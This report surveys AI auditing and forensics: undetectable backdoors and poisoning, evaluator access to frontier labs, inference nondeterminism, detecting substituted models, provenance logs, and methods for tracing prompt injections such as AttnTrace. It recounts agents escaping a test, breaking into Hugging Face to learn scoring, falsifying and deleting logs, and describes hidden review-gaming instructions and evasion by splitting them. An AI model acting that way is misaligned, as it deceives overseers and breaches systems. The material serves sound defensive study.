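A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model misbehave on inputs its creator knows how to produce. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, given standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing can detect. They imagine a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier, who could then sell applicants a tiny change to their details, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval.

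The proof uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update came from its maker. Anyone can check a signature, but forging one without the signer's secret key is infeasible. In simplified form, the backdoored classifier checks whether small details of the application contain a valid signature. If they do, it flips its decision, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two versions differ. Seeing other people's backdoored applications doesn't help the tester make a new one.

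This result assumes that the supplier controls the finished model, that the signature scheme is secure, and that the tester has realistic computing power and can only send queries. Because someone with the weights might notice the signature check, Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction, in which the supplier trains correctly on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers used in training. Even someone with the weights and training data then cannot feasibly distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. They prove this only for two simple kinds of classifier, which are very different from transformers.

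The theorem is not evidence that any supplier has done this. But a long record of clean tests doesn't prove that a supplier's model has no backdoor.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data is in a weaker position than a supplier who can write a backdoor directly into the weights. If training can teach a model the backdoor's secret rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. A rule that is too hard to learn can't get into the model this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. The defender still has to obtain examples that trigger the backdoor, which may be the hardest part, and Kaneko's proof does not cover backdoors that a supplier writes into the weights.

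### Whether auditors need more than queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that outside auditors need access to a model's internals and to information about its development. The paper points out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. Queries can reveal a failure, but they are weak evidence that none exists. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

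With the weights, auditors can search for inputs that cause failures using the model's gradients (which measure how small changes to an input would affect the output) instead of trial and error. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether harmful abilities resurface, and look for evidence about what it represents internally. Training data and internal test results help them trace a problem to its source. The DeepSeek-R1 study illustrates why this information matters, because CrowdStrike had the weights and still couldn't explain what it had found.

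Developers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets or let someone copy the model. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their tests through a restricted remote interface or in a secure room on the developer's premises. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors handle confidential records under contract. They add that developers regularly try to hire each other's researchers, so employees may be a bigger leak risk than auditors. They concede that nobody yet knows how to build a remote interface that is secure, flexible and comprehensive enough.

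Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend query access as the minimum for an informative audit. Query access exposes less of the developer's property, works on any kind of model and gives evidence about how the system behaves. This doesn't really contradict Casper and colleagues, since query access can be the minimum and still not be enough, and Cen and Alur also ask when auditors need more.

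In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small detection programs on three audit tasks, varying how much of the target model each program could see, how many queries it got and how large it was. One task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models. A program's score was the probability that it ranked a random lie above a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal activations, the programs averaged 0.90. With one layer of activations, they averaged 0.92 from 100 transcripts and reached 0.98 from 3,000.

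Extra queries can therefore make up for some missing access, but not always. In another task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's output for a different input. A detector given only the yes-or-no answer did no better than guessing, however much data it had. Access mattered much less for measuring the average difference in a model's decisions between two groups, because the outputs already contain the necessary information. The rate at which a model writes vulnerable code is also an average over outputs, so a security team measuring this would probably gain more from extra tests than from access to the weights.

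Even with full access and the most data, the lie detectors scored only 0.67 on new kinds of lies, compared with 0.99 on the kind they were trained on.

### Outside access in 2026

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside evaluators often had only query access at the start of 2026, and the developer decided whether they got more. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access, which leaves much to interpretation. But for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got access to the participating companies' most capable internal models and the raw reasoning traces.

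Pressure for more access grew after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

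In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic made a similar commitment and announced in October that it had started giving such access to a METR team (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI's programme followed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Assessors have less access to OpenAI than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work with a handful of models, raw reasoning traces and selected internal evaluations. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited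 Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Apollo's head of research complained in early December that OpenAI was treating a four-month assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

Publication is the other point of dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The information a company most wants to protect may be the same information readers need to judge a risk. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found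 most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, although METR could disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions they affected.

Cost may limit how widely this kind of evaluation is used. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which also notes that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

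Little of this access helps an ordinary security team directly. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes plans from OpenAI's announcement, and these concern whether models work against their developers and whether monitoring would catch it. A bank that wants to know whether mentioning a particular client makes its coding assistant less careful will still have to test that itself.

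## Recording and repeating a generation

Test results apply only to the system that was tested. If a bank tests its coding assistant in March and the assistant writes an unsafe query in June, someone has to establish whether it used the same model, settings and instructions both times. This requires a provenance record, a stored account of the model version, settings, inputs, tools and people involved in producing an output. Hohensinner and colleagues observe that provenance information is usually stored in metadata attached to the data it describes. Code that a programmer copies out of a chat window has no such metadata, so the surrounding software has to write the record when the model runs.

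A team might record a generation to show what ran, to run it again or to explain the result. Showing what ran only requires having saved the right details. Running it again also requires that the same model and software still be available. Neither a record nor a rerun explains the output. CrowdStrike, for example, had the weights and prompts for its DeepSeek-R1 test and could rerun it, but couldn't explain the result.

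Being able to repeat a generation exactly makes explanations of it easier to test. If the bank can reproduce its unsafe query exactly, it can delete an older unsafe query from the same file and see whether the new one changes. Otherwise, it would need many runs with and without the older query.

### Why identical prompts can give different text

Random sampling is the obvious reason the same prompt can produce different text. A team that runs its own model can remove this cause by fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws, or by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software always take the most probable token. Even then, the same prompt often produces different text.

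Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from an American AI company, starts with how computers add. They round after each addition, so the order matters:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

The computer keeps about 16 significant digits here, but $10^{20} + 0.1$ needs 22. In the first sum, the 0.1 is therefore lost before the subtraction. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. A language model adds long lists of numbers in every layer, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different scores for the next token.

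Thinking Machines found that differences in when a graphics processor's parallel cores finish mostly don't explain the changing order in language models. The common explanation is that whichever core finishes first adds its part first, but the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gave identical results every time.

The order of addition changes because servers process several customers' requests together in a batch. Each core can do a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts afterwards. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' traffic can affect the rounding in the bank's request.

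Thinking Machines ran Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City", and more differences followed.

A rounding error only changes the text when two tokens are almost tied, but a long answer has many places where this can happen, and every later token depends on the one that changed. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a case caused by a component that gave varying results even with a single request in the batch. At the 280th step, a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 and another token overtook it. Neighbouring numbers of that size are 0.125 apart in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language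 models, so the change was probably a single rounding step.

Qi and colleagues also ran 188 queries in which a model had to call an external tool, and two of them (about 1%) produced a different call when only the other requests in the batch changed. That rate may be tolerable for a chatbot, but an alert-triage model uses tool calls to search logs, and a different search might return nothing and lead the model to close an alert about a real attack.

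The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. This slows generation. In a separate test with a smaller model on one processor, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, have since cut the extra time from about 61.5% to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% fall in a whole batch's throughput when just one request in it needed repeatable output.

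The deterministic modes in finished products are also not always deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested those of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program, by comparing every score bit by bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, both programs' modes failed some comparisons of every kind, including those that changed the batch or reused stored intermediate results. A mismatch in the scores may not change the text, but a team that relies on exact repetition should test the mode on its own model. Qin and colleagues also built an engine with a formal proof of determinism. It passed all 5,488 comparisons but is slower than the ordinary modes.

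Qi and colleagues found a faster method, which fixes the shape of the calculation only for the requests that need it. It added less than 1% to the running time of ordinary batching in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. It guarantees identical output only while the hardware, software versions and batch size stay the same, so a replay may fail after an upgrade.

Customers of a hosted model can't install these fixes themselves. They may never get the same text again, so they should save it.

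### Finding out which model answered

A customer may not know which model produced the text. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a hosted model's name refers to a service, which the provider assembles from weights, hidden instructions, filters, settings and hardware. The provider can change any of these without changing the name. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more flattering, then reversed it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a week earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

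Providers may also route customers in different regions to different versions. Companies that host other developers' models may compress the weights to save memory, which can alter the answers. Some resellers appear to sell one model under another's name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one that charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

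For a time, OpenAI returned a code called `system_fingerprint` with each answer to identify the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes over two months in 2026, using the same prompt and settings each time. Each of the six model names they tested returned between 37 and 223 different codes. Even for names that include a release date, which customers treat as fixed versions, no code accounted for more than 19% of the answers. A customer therefore can't use the code to show that two answers came from the same system. A new code doesn't necessarily mean that the weights changed, because it may also reflect the hardware or server software, and OpenAI has never published exactly what it covers. OpenAI has since deprecated the field, and its newer interface omits it.

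The alternative is to identify the model from its behaviour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a hypothesis test. The tester assumes that the model has not changed and looks for answers that would be very unlikely if that were true. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, do this by asking the model to pick a letter, number or colour, because different models favour different answers.

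Suppose that the official service, asked 1,000 times to pick a colour, answers blue 600 times, green 300 times and red 100 times. A reseller's service, asked 50 times, gives 20 blue, 20 green and 10 red. Blue makes up 620 of the 1,050 answers, so if both services ran the same model, the reseller should have given about 29.5 blues. The test does the same for each colour and each service, then adds up the gaps:

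$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}} \approx 9.3$$

A total this large would arise by chance about 0.9% of the time. The full test uses five such questions and combines their probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_5$ into one:

$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

The formula lets one revealing question count even when the others provide no evidence. The colour question adds about 34 to the sum, while a question with $p_j = 0.5$ adds nothing. If the other four questions all had $p_j = 0.5$, the combined probability would be about 0.047, just low enough to reject the reseller's claim at the 5% level.

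Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 models, substituting each one for every other. With 50 answers per question, or 250 requests, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for the four models whose costs they analysed. Auditing one of these four cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-off charge of up to 96 cents for the reference answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) mentions an earlier project that monitored five models by running a benchmark four times a day, and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

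The accuracy figure covers 15 substitutions for every honest service, so false alarms would barely affect it. A company that audited an honest service daily at the 5% significance level would get about 18 false alarms a year, so it would do better to use a stricter level or repeat any failed test.

Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause. Miao and colleagues found that changed settings or hidden instructions could trigger an alarm even when the provider was running the right model. A dishonest provider might also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that the provider could mix answers from the genuine model and its substitute to weaken the signal.

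The test also needs a reference that the customer trusts. Someone who buys directly from the developer has no independent reference and can only compare new answers with that developer's earlier ones. This comparison can reveal a change, but it can't show that the model was the advertised one to begin with.

### What signed records add

The simplest signed record protects a log against later tampering. The logging software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a secret key. An auditor can then confirm that the record is the one the software signed. But the signature doesn't show that the contents were true. If a reseller lied about the model's name, the customer's signed log will contain the false name.

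To get round this, the provider can run the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware that can produce verifiable reports of the software loaded into it. In the design Ristea and Mavroudis describe, the hardware commits to the weights and configuration when the service starts, and signs every answer with a key tied to them. A customer can then check that an answer came from that configuration without seeing the weights. If the provider changes anything covered by the commitment, the next report will differ.

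This is much stronger evidence than a colour test, and it applies to the answer in question rather than the service in general. But the provider has to take part, and someone who controlled the whole signing system could still cheat. Ristea and Mavroudis add that AI systems don't yet have the key management this would need at commercial scale. Most security teams will therefore have to rely on their own logs for now, perhaps with occasional identity tests.

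### A record for one firewall rule

Suppose that in March a company asks a model for a firewall rule to block SMB (Windows file-sharing) connections from its office computers to the internet. The model writes a rule for addresses beginning with 10.20, and an engineer approves it. A useful record might look like this.

| Field | Invented entry | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 3 March, 10:42, ticket 4471: "Block outbound SMB from all offices" | Whether the model received the right task |
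| Model | Provider, service address, name requested, name returned and any signed report; for a self-hosted model, a hash of the weights | Whether the same model is still in use |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2, seed 7, length limit, server software version | Whether a rerun is a fair repetition |
| Context | Every instruction and message, with version 12 of the network map | Whether the model had all the office addresses |
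| Tool calls | Two searches of the equipment inventory, one of them empty | Whether the model looked for other offices |
| Output | The rule exactly as generated, with any reasoning trace the provider returned | Whether the fault was there before anyone edited the rule |
| Tests | Blocked 40 of 40 trial connections, all from head office | What the tests left out |
| Edits and approval | No edits; the engineer's name, the time, and what the approval screen displayed | Who accepted the rule, and on what evidence |
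| Deployment | Which firewall, when the rule went live, and any later changes | Whether the rule was active during an attack |

In October, an attacker uses SMB to send files out of a branch office whose addresses begin 10.21. If version 12 of the map lacked that branch, the mistake was in the map, and most models would have repeated it. The company should correct the map and check every other rule that relied on it. If the map included the branch, the model left it out, and the tests and the engineer both missed the omission. The company then knows what happened and may be able to reproduce it, but it can't tell from the record why the model left the branch out.

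Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, retrieved documents or configuration. With only the request and the rule from such logs, the investigator could not tell whether the map was wrong or the model had made the mistake.

The software around the model should write the record and store it where the model can't change it. The record also needs protection from people, since it contains a map of the company's network. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat tools that record AI systems' actions as security-critical infrastructure, because some systems have begun to cover up their misbehaviour.

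### What records settled about the Hugging Face break-in

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 of these messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions, including their raw reasoning traces.

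The investigators used these records to identify who took part. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. To check the transcripts against the board, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

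The motive remained an inference. METR wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports an analysis of the reasons in the agents' reasoning traces. The most common was learning about the scoring, but some agents were after solutions to particular tasks, or shared infrastructure and login credentials. These reasons are easy to count, but it is less certain that they drove the agents' behaviour.

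The investigators might have learned more by restarting an agent just before it joined, removing any mention of the scoring from its context and seeing whether it still took part. But OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident, so the investigators couldn't run it again, although they had a record of the original run.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them approximately. Most were missing a little activity. Over 7% contained entries that the agents had deliberately falsified, although all the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments. The agents also tried to edit or delete their logs afterwards. METR found no sign that they succeeded but could not rule it out.

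A complete log can also be too long to read reliably, which limits its use. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. It made mistakes that took them some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require some of this record-keeping, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign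 competent people to oversee it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

Many security tools will probably fall outside them even then. The Act treats AI safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity, so a model that only writes firewall rules seems to be exempt. A tool that watches employees for signs of insider threats is more likely to count as high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour.

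Where the duties do apply, the words "under their control" leave out logs held by other companies. Piernot points out that an AI-assisted decision may involve the company using the system, its software supplier, a cloud provider and the model's developer, each of which holds part of the evidence. The company that has to explain the decision may have only the final verdict. Article 26 gives it no automatic claim to its suppliers' logs, so it needs a contract that provides the missing fields and requires notice when the model changes.

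The contract should also set a longer retention period. The firewall rule dates from March and the attack from October, so a supplier that kept its logs for six months would have deleted its record of what the model received.

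## Tracing an output to passages in the prompt

A complete record of the bank's unsafe query contains everything the model received, but it doesn't show which part of that material led to the quotation mark. Context attribution scores each passage of the context by its estimated contribution to the output. A passage can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a single word. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) bases the score on how much the output's probability would change without the passage.

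Tracing an output means finding the passages that caused it, whether or not they support it. Suppose a model misreads a log entry about a failed login and reports that an intruder got in. Nothing in the log supports the report, but an investigator still needs to find the entry that caused it.

Let $f(S)$ be the probability that the model writes the same output when given the request and only the passages in the set $S$. The output can be a whole answer or a small part of one. The investigator can test the quotation mark alone by keeping the start of the line fixed and measuring the probability of that one token. Somebody has to suspect an output before using these methods, so they don't help with a wrongly closed alert that nobody has noticed.

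### Removing one passage at a time

The obvious method, leave-one-out, deletes one passage, measures the probability again, and puts the passage back before deleting the next. If $N$ is the full set of passages, passage $i$ gets the score

$$f(N) - f(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Deleting one passage at a time works when a single passage is responsible, but it fails when two passages would each have been enough. Suppose the bank's model received an old function that pastes a customer's name into a query (A), a wiki page with sample code that does the same (B), and a licence notice (C). It writes the unsafe line if it sees A or B, and the safe line otherwise. Deleting only A or only B changes nothing because the other is still there. All three passages score zero, so the scores don't distinguish the two causes from the irrelevant licence notice.

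An attacker can exploit this weakness by repeating an instruction. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in documents that averaged more than 10,000 words. They split each document into 100-word passages and used each method to identify the five most important. Only 17 to 21% of the passages identified by leave-one-out contained any of the malicious text.

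Leave-one-out is also slow, because it needs a run of the model for every passage. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that estimates all the scores together. It uses the model's gradients to measure what happens when many tokens, in random combinations, count slightly less, then extrapolates to removing each one completely. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ runs, however long the prompt is. This guarantee depends on an assumption called stability, which roughly means that complicated interactions between tokens have little effect. Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model. The algorithm wouldn't help the bank, though, because the correct leave-one-out scores for A and B are zero.

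The opposite test gives the model one passage at a time and measures how likely the output is. This identifies A and B, but it misses passages that only work together. Wang and colleagues planted one text that gave Bob's favourite phrase as "No idea" and another containing an instruction to answer with Bob's favourite phrase. Neither text has much effect alone, and testing passages one at a time found only 14% of the malicious passages.

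### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with both problems by considering every combination of passages. Imagine adding the passages to an empty context one at a time and crediting each with the change in $f$ when it arrives. A passage's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

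Here $n$ is the number of passages, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in $S$ come before passage $i$.

The bank's three passages have six possible orders. A comes before B in three of them (ABC, ACB and CAB) and gets full credit in those, because the model switches to the unsafe line when A arrives. In the other three, B has already caused the switch. A's value is therefore 3/6, or one half. B also gets one half, and C gets zero.

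The table compares this case with one where the model writes the unsafe line only if the prompt contains both A and B. C scores zero throughout.

| Method | Either A or B is enough | The model needs both A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | A 0, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |
| Supply one passage at a time | A 1, B 1 | A 0, B 0 |
| Shapley values | A ½, B ½ | A ½, B ½ |

Shapley values identify the right passages in both cases but don't distinguish between the cases, so the bank can't use them to decide how many passages to delete. Deleting one is enough if the model needs both, but the bank has to delete both if either passage alone can cause the problem. Whatever the scores, a team should delete the passages it suspects and run the model again.

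The exact calculation requires computing $f$ for every subset of the passages, and each extra passage doubles the number of subsets. Three passages have 8 subsets, 20 have about a million, and 200 have about $10^{60}$. Software therefore averages over a few random orders instead. With five orders, 68% of the Shapley method's picks in one of Wang and colleagues' three datasets contained malicious text. With 20 orders, 95% did, but tracing each answer took 31 minutes.

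### ContextCite

ContextCite, which appeared in 2024, saves time by assuming that the effects of the passages roughly add up. It removes a random selection of sentences, measures the probability of the original output, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a linear model to the results:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_nv_n$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was present and 0 if it wasn't. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the output, which suits a linear model better than a probability because it has no upper or lower limit. The fitting procedure, LASSO, minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_i |w_i|$, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. This allows ContextCite to use fewer measurements than there are sentences, provided that only a few sentences matter.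 In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random removals were enough.

The assumption fails in the bank's case, but not badly. A linear model fitted directly to the probabilities, without the penalty, would give A and B weights of one half each and C a weight of zero. Its predictions would be wrong by 0.25 for every combination of passages, because it can't represent "either is enough", but it would still identify the right two passages.

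Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with two small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the top-ranked sentences and measured how much the output's probability fell. Using 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and semantic similarity. A small drop can also mean that the model could produce the answer without the context. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) examines this problem.

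In tests with malicious text planted in the context, ContextCite ranked that text first more than 95% of the time. Two of the test sets were small, however. One had 20 handwritten attacks, and the other had 22 strings of characters that a program had optimised to make the model refuse a request. ContextCite did worse when an attack only slightly changed the answer. In one such case, the planted text made the model mention 10-ball pool in an otherwise ordinary answer about a pool player, and ContextCite still ranked the planted text in the top three.

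Another apparent failure may have been a correct result. In an article about Tupper Lake, New York, ContextCite ranked the planted string below a sentence about a war protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to summarise the article even without the string, so the sentence about the protester was probably the real cause of the refusal, and the researchers had wrongly labelled the string as the cause.

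### Searching a long context

TracLLM scores groups of passages before it scores individual ones. To find five passages among 200, it starts with eight groups of 25. It estimates a score for each group, keeps the best five, splits each in half and repeats the process. By the sixth round, every remaining group is a single passage. The number of model runs therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of passages.

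Wang and colleagues made two changes to improve accuracy. A passage that matters only in combination with another gets little credit in many orders, so TracLLM averages only the highest 20% of each passage's credits. It also runs the search with three scoring methods (leave-one-out, single passages and Shapley values) and uses each passage's highest score.

The search with Shapley values provably finds every responsible passage if the output depends on those passages in one of the two ways in the table above. The Shapley values for the groups must also be exact, and the search must look for at least as many passages as are responsible. Real outputs rarely fit either pattern exactly, and the software estimates the values from 20 random orders.

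### Using attention weights

ContextCite and TracLLM both run the model many times on altered prompts. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the attention weights that a transformer already computes as it processes text. The simplest version feeds the context and the output back into the model and averages the weights between each passage and the output across all layers. A passage with a higher average presumably had more influence.

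This simple average has two problems. Most of the attention a passage receives tends to fall on a few tokens, such as full stops, so averaging over all its tokens dilutes the signal. The weights at each position must add up to one, so when several passages push the model towards the same output, they share the attention and none stands out.

AttnTrace therefore averages the attention scores of only the five highest-scoring tokens in each passage. It also draws a random 40% of the passages, scores them without the rest, and repeats this 30 times. Competing passages appear together less often in these smaller samples, so each gets a clearer score.

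The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, MuSiQue. Wang and colleagues planted an instruction five times in documents averaging about 11,000 words.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Picks that contained malicious text | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probability of a given text | 17% | 192 seconds |
| One passage at a time | Probability of a given text | 94% | 4 seconds |
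| Shapley values, 20 orders | Probability of a given text | 95% | 1,876 seconds |
| ContextCite, 500 removals | Probability of a given text | 72% | 411 seconds |
| TracLLM | Probability of a given text | 94% | 404 seconds |
| AttnTrace | Attention weights | 99% | 22 seconds |

Testing one passage at a time did as well as TracLLM in a hundredth of the time, because each copy of the instruction could control the answer by itself. This test is therefore weak evidence about harder cases. When two planted texts had to work together, TracLLM found 95% of the malicious passages in its original test, while testing one passage at a time found 14%. AttnTrace later found 98% in the same set-up, taking 21 seconds per answer.

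The methods also differed more when the planted documents contained false facts instead of instructions. On the HotpotQA dataset, 95% of the passages AttnTrace picked were malicious, compared with 80% for TracLLM and 77% for the single-passage method. The same group at Pennsylvania State University developed TracLLM and AttnTrace and ran these comparisons, so an independent test would be useful.

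Most customers of hosted models can't get the model's probabilities or attention weights, but they can use an open-weight model as a stand-in. Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the same contexts as GPT-5, along with GPT-5's answers, and used Llama's attention weights to trace which passages caused those answers. When the context contained three planted copies of the instruction, this method found 92% of the malicious passages.

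Llama's attention weights are not evidence of what happened inside GPT-5. The method probably works because a planted command attracts attention in almost any model, but an old unsafe query might affect two models quite differently. A test on GPT-5 gave stronger evidence, as the attack's success rate fell from 60% to zero after the researchers removed the five passages AttnTrace had picked.

### Investigating an attack

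Forensic tracing searches for the text that caused a known bad output. The newspaper Nikkei found that researchers at 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from AI models. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review one such paper, and it strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace, again with Llama as a stand-in, searched the 18,350 words in 36 seconds and gave the highest score to the section with the hidden instruction. A search for "ignore all previous instructions" would also have found it, but attackers can easily vary their wording.

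Attribution can also make other security tools more useful. In a test with long contexts, DataSentinel, which detects malicious instructions, flagged every harmless document. When it checked only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6% of harmless cases and missed 0% to 21% of attacks, depending on the type. But AttnTrace is too slow to check every step of an agent that has to respond immediately.

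An attacker who knows about AttnTrace could try to write text that controls the answer while attracting little of the model's attention. Wang and colleagues searched for such text with an optimisation program, but AttnTrace still ranked the result first in every successful attack. Splitting an instruction into four pieces evaded AttnTrace better. Its top five picks included 77 to 87% of the malicious passages, and its top ten included 88 to 98%. But GPT-4o-mini resisted the split instruction so well that the researchers had to remove the user's own instruction to test the attack.

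Tracing is harder when an agent takes many actions, because steps that serve the attacker are mixed with steps the user wanted. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a method that starts from a suspicious tool call and works backwards through the earlier calls that departed from the user's task, until it reaches the web page or email that contained the attacker's instruction. Across two datasets, the method found the point of entry in 94% of cases.

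### Models that return only text

A customer who gets neither probabilities nor attention weights can still delete part of a prompt and see whether the answer changes. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) removes each part of a three-part prompt in turn, samples several answers, and counts how often they differ from the original answer.

TracLLM has a text-only version that replaces the probability with BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases two texts share. With three planted instructions, it found 90% of the malicious passages behind GPT-4o-mini's answers, which were short. BLEU would probably work less well for code, where an unsafe query and a safe one can differ by only a few characters.

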